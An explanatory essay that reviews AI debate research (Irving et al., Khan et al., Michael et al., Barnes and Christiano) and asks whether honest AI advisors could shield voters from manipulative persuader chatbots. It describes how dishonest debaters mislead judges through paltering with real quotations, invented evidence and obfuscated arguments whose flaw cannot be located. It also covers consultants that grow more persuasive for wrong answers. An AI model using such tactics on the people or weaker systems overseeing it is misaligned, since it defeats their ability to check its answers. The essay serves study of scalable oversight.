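# Do AI debate experiments show that honest AI advisors could protect citizens from manipulation?

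## What is the hope for honest AI advisors, and how could debate experiments support it?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model that knows less than the debaters. AI safety researchers devised debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In several experiments judges have tended to pick the correct answer, and this has encouraged a wider hope that honest AI advisors could protect citizens from AI systems built to mislead them.

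Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages a voter in the last week of a mayoral race and asks what worries her. She says her rent. The chatbot replies that rents in the city rose 9% in the two years after the rival candidate's housing plan passed. The figure is correct, but the chatbot leaves out that rents in neighbouring cities rose 15% over the same period. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. The voter's own AI advisor reads the message and adds the missing comparison, with a link to the statistics. The campaign's chatbot is a persuader, an AI system set to move a person towards a chosen view. The voter's system is a defensive advisor, which works for a citizen and answers, flags or corrects attempts to mislead that citizen.

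The case is invented, but researchers have worried about similar ones for some years. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user what she thought of a televised debate between two candidates, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of them. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, point out that doorstep canvassing can durably change people's attitudes, and that language models could soon canvass on an unprecedented scale because it is easy to prompt them to hold persuasive conversations.

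### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Debate was first proposed to address a problem in training AI systems. Developers teach these systems to behave well partly by having people rate what they do, which works only where people can tell good behaviour from bad. For example, a person who cannot show a robot how to do a backflip can still recognise a good one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks, where even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. Methods for such tasks are called scalable oversight, because they aim to let people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the researcher Sam Bowman described the hope that people would never have to defer much to the model, because whenever they relied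 on an answer, the process would have led a human to fully understand why it was correct.

The 2018 proposal has a second system look for flaws in the first one's answer. The second system may be mistaken about a flaw, so the first may reply, and the exchange becomes a debate. In the simplest version, both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, and each system learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

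Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater looks for the other's weakest point, which narrows the dispute to a single line of argument. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues offer theoretical grounds for this claim but say that experiments must test whether it holds in any particular setting.

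Their first experiment used images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels revealed this way, the judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. With four, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The dishonest program could not fake pixels, so it could mislead only by choosing which true ones to show, a simple form of paltering. When it did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest program's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%. The result is encouraging about debate's ability to counter selective evidence, but the rules of the game guaranteed that all the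 evidence was genuine.

Later experiments replaced pixels with arguments in ordinary language. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used humans as the experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a lone expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran debates between language models and found that judges picked the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. Work on the 2018 idea continues with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body.

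The original proposal differs in two ways from the situation a voter's advisor would face. Irving and colleagues meant debate chiefly as a training method. Once the systems have learned to give answers that would survive a debate, a developer can show users the answers without the debate. The proposal also leaves both systems free to choose what to argue for, including the same answer, so that neither is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. A voter's advisor, however, has to argue with the persuader live, in front of the voter, and the campaign has already decided which side the persuader is on.

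Even so, supervising an AI system is close to taking advice from it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems. If the scheme worked, it could train advisors to be honest and give reason to think that an honest advisor would win its arguments. The hope that AI advisors could protect citizens from manipulation depends on the advisors winning arguments as well as being honest.

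### Who has proposed defensive AI, and in what form

Several writers have proposed forms of defensive AI, some without reference to debate, and their proposals differ. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, suggests building systems that can tell manipulative content from informative content on a large scale, which individuals would use to filter what they read. Barnes also suggests that society could learn to recognise AI systems that manipulate, and ban them or attach disclaimers. The same essay warns that a helpful assistant could itself become a danger. If it is reliable on everyday matters, where its user can check it, she may come to trust it so much that she asks it questions whose answers she cannot check and lets it summarise the news for her. Barnes treats getting a system to explain correctly, instead of merely persuading, as a special case of the alignment problem,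 which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Systems trained naively on customer feedback will tend to tell customers what they like to hear.

Burtell and Woodside suggest training an AI system to spot false or deceptive language from another AI and warn the person reading it. This is one of several responses they offer, and they don't expect any of them to work perfectly.

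Summerfield and colleagues look to automated fact-checking. In one study they review, ChatGPT sorted more than 20,000 news items that people had already fact-checked and agreed with the human verdicts about 70% of the time. It did equally well on events later than its training data, which suggests that it was estimating plausibility rather than checking facts as a person would. They expect more reliable services to follow, but see a separate problem in getting people to heed them. In another study, participants were no less willing to believe and share items when ChatGPT had flagged them as false.

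The most personal version of this hope comes from Sandy Pentland, a computational social scientist at Stanford and MIT. On the podcast SuperDataScience, Pentland recounted asking residents of Washington, D.C. what they wanted from AI in city government. They wanted a personal AI to defend them against the city by dealing with the regulations, finding opportunities and filling out the forms. Pentland told much the same story, without the talk of defence, in *Sandy Pentland* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* is a joint project with the advocacy group Consumer Reports to build AI agents that serve consumers' interests rather than those of vendors or platforms. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop, describes a vision in which such agents might one day act as legal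 fiduciaries, with the kind of duty a trustee owes a beneficiary. A law-journal article, *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), similarly proposes trusted personal agents that would question and contest consequential decisions made by institutions' AI systems.

Such loyal agents protect people mostly by acting in their place. In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), Pentland explains that a shopping agent never sees the smiling people in an advertisement and "just looks at the specs, the price, and peer experiences." The emotional appeal fails because it never reaches the buyer. Voting is harder to delegate because the citizen has to make up her own mind. Pentland would not want an AI to do it for her, since he said on SuperDataScience that anyone whose AI tells them what to do has made a mistake. In politics, then, the persuader's message does reach the citizen, and the advisor has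 to protect her by helping her think better.

### Tarsney's defensive systems

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) works out this form of protection in the most detail. Tarsney first defines deception by comparing a statement's effect on a person with what that same person would think under better conditions. Unlike ordinary definitions, this one doesn't require an intent to deceive, since it is controversial whether AI systems have intentions. It can also cover the chatbot in the rent example, which a ban on false statements would miss because the chatbot made none. The comparison is with the person's own views because Tarsney doesn't want regulators or developers to decide what citizens ought to believe and count every departure from that as deception.

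A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a question or choice if she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to deliberate, given the difficulty. The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion. Tarsney chose this standard so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they come to think. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

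In the simplest case, the beliefs are probabilities. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the housing plan pushed up rents, but would put it at 60% if she had all the records and time to study them. A message that tends to lower her estimate to 40% is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true. So is one that tends to raise her estimate to 80%, because it moves her from 10 points away from her considered view to 20 points away.

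Tarsney defines a defensive system as an AI system trained to detect or counteract misleading behaviour in other AI systems. It would assess individual statements and supply missing context, much as the voter's advisor did. It could also flag as untrustworthy any model or campaign that regularly put out misleading content. Developers could train it by rewarding replies that lead people to the beliefs they would have reached through sustained inquiry, or by having human evaluators research a claim themselves before scoring the reply. Regulators might run such systems and require their notes on all AI-generated content. Tarsney would support this only with very strong assurance of political neutrality, for example if the human feedback used in training came from a random sample of the population. A less intrusive option would be for a charity to offer a browser plug-in.

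Tarsney also proposes disclosure rules to make a defensive system's work easier. AI-generated content would have to come with the name of the model that wrote it, the prompt and the full unedited output. The system could then check, for instance, whether a campaign had asked its chatbot to mislead.

Tarsney describes three differences between a defensive system and an AI in a debate. A defensive system has to respond to whatever misleading statement turns up, rather than argue over a question fixed in advance. It may face opponents with quite different designs and training, whereas debaters are identical or similar systems. And it might post a single reply that the persuader never sees, instead of arguing back and forth. Tarsney still expects the defender to have a natural advantage, and cites Irving and colleagues' conjecture about lies and refutations as a parallel.

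### The argument in seven premises

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe how a second model can produce counterarguments for a single user, a laboratory supervising its own systems, or a whole public exposed to misinformation. They write that this protects people on the assumption that "a good guy with an LLM" (a large language model) can successfully counter deceptive content from another LLM, and they take the debate experiments as some support for that assumption.

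Two measures help to state the argument exactly. Persuasiveness is how often a speaker wins the judge over, whether or not it is right. Truth advantage is how much more persuasive the same speaker is when arguing for the correct side than for the incorrect one. The argument from debate experiments to citizens' advisors then needs seven premises:

1. Truth has an advantage in debate. A debater wins the judge over more often when it has the correct answer to defend.
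2. The advantage grows with skill. As debaters become more persuasive, the gap between arguing for the truth and arguing against it widens, so that better AI helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.
3. The advantage does not depend on the laboratory set-up. Khan and colleagues, for example, gave their debaters a source text from which they could produce verified quotes. Truth must keep its edge in open persuasion, meaning attempts to change minds outside a refereed procedure, with no guarantee that the other side is heard.
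4. Citizens hear both sides. The correction about rents has to reach the voter who received the chatbot's message.
5. The dispute has a true answer. Whether the housing plan raised rents is a factual question, even if a hard one. Whether the city should put tenants before homeowners is at least partly a question of values.
6. The advisor is about as able as the persuader. A campaign might pay for a much stronger model than the one on a voter's phone.
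7. Citizens use the advisor and can tell that it is honest. A persuader can call itself an honest advisor too.

If all seven premises hold, citizens with honest advisors should usually end up closer to the truth than deceptive AI would have left them, and the protection should improve as AI does. The debate experiments bear directly on premises 1 and 2. An experimenter can arrange much of what premises 4 to 7 assert about public life, by choosing a question with a known answer, matching the debaters evenly, and recruiting a judge who agrees to take part and reads both sides. If the premises hold only in part, the conclusion is weaker or narrower. Without premise 2, for instance, truth could still have an edge, but we would have no reason to expect that edge to grow as the models improve. And where a dispute is partly about facts and partly about values, the argument covers only the facts.

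## What did the experiments find when debaters became more persuasive?

The first two premises are that truth has an advantage in debate and that this advantage grows with the debaters' skill. Both rest largely on one set of experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about short stories that the judge could not read. Because the debaters were models, the researchers could vary their skill and measure how the judge's accuracy changed.

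### Debating a story the judge cannot read

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used only its science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to know. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong, so the answers were definite but took careful reading to find. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one.

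Both debaters had the full story, while the judge had only the question and the two answers, which researchers call an information gap. In each of three rounds, the debaters read all the earlier arguments, then wrote new ones at the same time, in at most 150 words each. They were told to present a case, then attack the opponent's case, then answer the opponent's attack. In the consultancies, the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. The consultant had up to 300 words per argument so that judges in both procedures saw a similar amount of text.

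Debaters could support their claims with quotations. A simple program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. At first, model judges believed unverified quotations just as readily as verified ones, and the marks made a difference only after the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

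One of the published debates is about a story in which a girl called Teena goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer was that they look for uranium, find none and have lunch, and the wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes, using a real quotation to give a false impression, much as the campaign's chatbot did with the figure on rents. The honest debater replied that Eddie gives the explanation later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

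### Making debaters more persuasive without the right answers

In the main experiments, Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by choosing among drafts, a method called best-of-N sampling, rather than by retraining them. A debater wrote N versions of its next argument, with N up to 32. A second model, which could not see the story, read each version next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely a judge was to side with the debater. The debater then used the version with the highest estimate.

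They also tried critique and refinement. Another model, this time with access to the story, wrote as many as 16 critiques of a draft. A preference model picked the most helpful critique, and the debater used it to revise its argument. Best-of-N worked better, though its benefits levelled off at around 16 drafts.

The selection favoured whatever would persuade the judge, whichever side the debater was on, and neither method used the right answers. If fooling the judge had been easier than informing it, the same procedure could have made the judge less accurate.

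Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate. Over a set of N questions (here N is the number of questions, not drafts), it is

win rate of debater 1 = (questions on which the judge picks debater 1's answer) / N

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the researchers ran each match twice with the sides swapped and averaged the two win rates. A debater that averages above 50% is more persuasive than its opponent, and measuring this doesn't require knowing the right answers.

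Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of drafting and critique, then played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. From the win rates the researchers computed Elo ratings, scores of skill borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, then

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Only the differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, Claude 2.1 writing a single draft, to zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of −60. The 201-point gap means that GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between the two.

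### How a gap in ratings becomes accuracy

To find the truth advantage, the researchers used the right answers after all, but only to analyse the results. They gave each debater one rating for the debates in which it defended the correct answer and another for those in which it defended the incorrect one. When two copies of the same model debate each other, one copy has the correct answer and the other has the incorrect one. The judge is right whenever the first copy wins, so

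judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect rating − correct rating)/400))

If a model had equal ratings on both sides, the judge would be right 50% of the time. A 100-point gap would raise that to 64%, and a 200-point gap to 76%.

The second premise requires that extra skill help the honest side more, because equal gains on both sides leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a model has a rating of 200 when arguing for the correct answer and 0 when arguing for the incorrect one. If better drafting adds 100 points to both ratings, the gap stays at 200 and accuracy stays at 76%. If it adds 150 points to the correct side and 50 to the incorrect side, the average improvement is the same, but the gap grows to 300 and accuracy rises to 85%.

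In the tournament, models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and the gap was larger for models with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each debater argue with each other on 400 new questions. The higher a debater's overall rating, the more often the judge reached the right answer. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debating skill.

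These accuracy figures describe debates between equally skilled models, and a weak honest debater would be less likely to win against a strong dishonest one. The tournament also covered a modest range of skill, since its models date from 2023 and had no special training in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained debaters, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) revisited the problem of judges weaker than the models they assess.

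### Results with model and human judges

For the main comparison between procedures, GPT-4-Turbo chose each argument from 16 drafts. The judges' accuracy was as follows.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate raised the judge's accuracy about three-fifths of the way from chance to that level, while consultancy left it only slightly better than chance.

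Khan and colleagues trained 30 people from a paid annotation service and kept 21 as human judges, chosen because they tended to agree with one another and explained their decisions well. The researchers did not select for accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key. In the final test, the judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. They did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could take part (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

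The judges also stated how confident they were. Judges are well calibrated if the answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. People were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, though they tended to be underconfident after debates. Model judges were overconfident. When the researchers set aside decisions people made on finished debates with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised it to between 95% and 98%.

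Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Model judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters. Longer debates didn't help either, and weaker model judges became less accurate after the second round. The judge's contribution seems to have mattered less than the presence of an informed opponent.

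The evidence that *more persuasive* debaters help human judges is weaker than these results may suggest, because the trend across twenty debaters comes from model judges. The researchers ran one further experiment with human judges, using two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The judges were less accurate with either of them than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the second premise predicts. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, although the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues took this to mean that people and models differ in what persuades them. The comparison also used a different batch of questions. In all the trials with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without judge participation stayed between 86% and 92%, despite changes in prompts, drafting and argument length. The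 experiments therefore show that people judge more accurately with strong debaters than with weak ones, but not that their accuracy rises steadily as debaters become more persuasive.

### More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate

In consultancy, by contrast, the model judge's accuracy fell as consultants chose from more drafts. The extra drafts helped them persuade the judge more often, especially when they were defending the wrong answer.

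This is a danger with any lone speaker. The consultant is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of how often it believes a correct consultant and how often it disbelieves an incorrect one. If a judge believes correct consultants 90% of the time and incorrect ones 40% of the time, its accuracy is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. If better drafting raises the two rates of belief to 95% and 65%, the consultant has become more persuasive on both sides, but the judge's accuracy falls to the average of 95% and 35%, or 65%. If the judge always believed the consultant, its accuracy would be 50%.

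Debate between equals has no such limit. Only one of the two copies can win, however skilled both become, so greater skill can keep improving accuracy if it helps the honest copy more.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants' earlier training explains the pattern. Developers had trained the models on human ratings of their answers, which made them good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones. Choosing among many drafts let them find deceptive arguments that they would seldom have produced on the first attempt.

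The human judges' mistakes show how the deception worked. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and the researchers read the transcript of every mistake. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In one case, the question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that Gorka was using a false name and quoted residents who did not know him. The correct answer was that Gorka was a visitor from another star system. The story contains a line about his people visiting "every habitable star system," but the consultant never quoted it. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, received more quotations from puzzled residents, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

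A judge who hasn't read the story cannot tell whether a consultant has shown no contrary evidence because none exists or because it is hiding some. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing line. The most common source of error in debates was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which occurred in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues concluded that better debaters should raise accuracy further, though a dishonest debater would presumably improve as well.

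### What the result depends on

Khan and colleagues state three main limits on their findings.

The debaters' only advantage over the judge was information. More capable AI may also reason better than its judges, and debate had failed in the researchers' preliminary tests of that situation. They had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard benchmarks, with no hidden text. On nine of the benchmarks, debate did worse than the best of several simpler methods in which a single model answered the question. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters, and the arguments did not help it. They explained the first failure by noting that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer for itself. They suspected that the second happened because the weaker judge was not good enough at weighing arguments. A voter may face both gaps, since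 a persuader could have more facts and also reason better about them.

The second limit is that training had made the models tend towards honesty. Models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. The researchers reduced this by rewording the prompts and choosing questions with plausible wrong answers, but some of the measured truth advantage may still come from this tendency, and a campaign could use a model without it. The consultancy results count somewhat against this explanation, because the same models became much better at defending wrong answers once they could choose among drafts. In debate, the same kind of selection still favoured the truth, but the only arguments available were those that honesty-trained models would write. The researchers leave open whether debate would work with deliberately deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025)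 addresses a related gap, which is that a debater defending an incorrect answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false.

The third limit is that judges need evidence they can trust. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

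Among debaters built on the same model, those that had chosen among drafts or revised after critique used more verified quotations, and weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. Both the judges and the model that picked the drafts had instructions to reward verified quotations. Debaters were therefore persuasive partly because they were good at finding genuine evidence. In politics, a persuader might gain more from flattery, repetition or appeals to group loyalty, and the experiment provides no evidence that getting better at these tactics would favour the truth.

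Even verified quotations can mislead. One debate was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors from space tell each other why they have come. One is looking for meat, and the other is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. Both debaters quoted real lines, and each claimed that Paul had spoken the one that supported its answer. The program could confirm that the words were in the story but not who had said them. The honest debater kept repeating the same quotation instead of adding the next line, in which Paul complains that wars spoil good meat. The judge chose the wrong answer, partly because the dishonest debater's quotation was marked as verified. A link to official statistics could make a misleading political message seem credible in the same way.

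When the researchers announced their work on an online forum, these limits prompted objections to its title and abstract. One reader said the title turned the outcome of particular experiments into a general rule, and suggested changing "Leads" to "Led". The reader worried that people in AI governance might see only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good for truth. Another reader accepted the title, given how little space a title has, but thought the abstract was overstated. This reader wanted it to say that the result came from one dataset and from debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. Valentine, a co-author, replied that the team had tried to be both concise and accurate, had not done well enough, and would add the caveats. Khan and colleagues kept the title, and the abstract in the conference proceedings has neither caveat. The version they posted in July 2024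 has both, naming the reading task and describing the judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters.

### Earlier experiments with human debaters

Earlier studies using the same collection of questions had been less encouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer and to pick supporting extracts from the story. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some workers had only the story, some also had the extracts, and some had the story, the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments.

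The writers in that study had not seen each other's work, so they could not rebut it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per decision and let them abstain. When judges had only the story and the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit. The slight rise in wrong answers disappeared when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

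These null results conflict less with the later findings than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus evidence with evidence alone, and their judges could also look at the story. Khan and colleagues' headline figures compare debate with no help or with a lone consultant. When Khan and colleagues tested evidence alone, their model judges also did better without the arguments. Together, the studies suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from two opposed parties searching a text for evidence. If so, a voter's advisor might protect her best by showing her the missing figures and arguing little.

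*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 study, hid the story from the judge entirely and allowed a real exchange. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to both debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right after 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, even though the debates were only about two-thirds as long. The difference in accuracy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

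With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy: judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated itself, supplied little new evidence and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues interpret the difference between GPT-4 and skilled humans as a sign that more skilled experts make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern by improving models step by step. The comparison with humans is weak evidence on its own, because judges' accuracy with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from their accuracy with humans in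 either format.

It is not entirely clear why GPT-4 did so much better as a debater in the 2024 experiments. Choosing among drafts cannot fully explain it, since debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which used GPT-4 without that step. Michael and colleagues had suspected that they had not worked hard enough on GPT-4's instructions.

All of these studies used questions about fictional stories, in which the judges had no stake. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges began 91% of the debates with their confidence split almost evenly between the two answers. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, and note that they did not test judges who already held strong views.

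## Why would truth have an advantage in a debate, and when would it not?

Whether debate would work on political questions depends partly on why honest debaters tended to win when the questions were about stories. The usual explanation is that a lie has to be consistent with everything the judge can check, so an opponent needs to expose only one inconsistency.

Irving and colleagues tried this in an informal game between people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who could not see it had to decide which animal it showed. The debaters could say whatever they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel. In one example, Alice truthfully says that the animal is a cat and draws a small rectangle around what she says is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the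 top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to explain those pixels too, and each new explanation gives Alice something else to check. When he runs out of explanations, she reveals the decisive pixel and wins.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once players knew how to play. They did not test this formally, and they acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

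### How a debate narrows to one checkable point

Their proposal also contains a mathematical example, simplified here with small numbers. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25, but Alice says 26. The judge has no time to test 100 numbers, so the rules require Alice to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them has to be wrong. She says 15 up to 50, which is true, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are really 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that in the same way. After seven splits, she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob.

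The judge has tested one number instead of 100. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits, since each one halves what is left. If Alice had given the true count at every stage, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that can make only quick checks. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions H can settle with different kinds of help:

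- With no help, H can settle only the questions it can answer quickly by itself. This class of problems is called P.
- With one adviser, H can settle any question where a "yes" has a short proof, because the adviser finds the proof and H checks it. This class is NP. A sudoku is a familiar case, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to find.
- With an adviser and a critic, Alice makes a statement x and Bob makes a reply y. Alice wins only if some x survives every possible y, which in symbols is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question.
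- With many alternating turns, each turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. H can then settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length. A novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move in Go was good, but can watch two masters play the game out and count the score. Similarly, a limited judge can settle questions far beyond what it could work out alone if both debaters argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

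### What the players and the judge must be like

For the argument to carry over to real debates, the players must meet several conditions:

- They play perfectly. Bob must always know which half of the range contains the false count.
- They are about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute.
- They want opposite outcomes, so that Bob gains nothing by letting a lie pass.
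- They cannot fake the evidence they reveal. There is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

Khan and colleagues met the last condition with verified quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has models argue about solutions to mathematics problems. It instead instructs the judge to count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater may have made the theorem up.

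The judge must get the final point right and rule against a debater caught in a single false step, but people may do neither. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They also point out that if Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, the judge may still be swayed by the moving point even after Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading.

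AI judges can also fail to use a flaw that a debater has found. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reviews 12 debates about logic problems that its strongest judge judged incorrectly. In 11, the judge made a logical error, although the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The assumption of perfect play has turned out to be a serious weakness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

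Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose makers multiplied two large primes so that recovering them would be practically impossible for anyone else. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that there is no such factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. If she always could, she could close in on the factors just as Bob closed in on 91.

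The dishonest debater can now make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but he can't tell which. The judge then has two complicated arguments and two vague objections. Spot checks help very little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn that an error in the honest proof, if there were one, would be much easier to find. But for the physics questions, they could construct dishonest arguments that they saw no way to tell apart from honest ones.

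A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a large set of plausible claims to argue from, many of them false.

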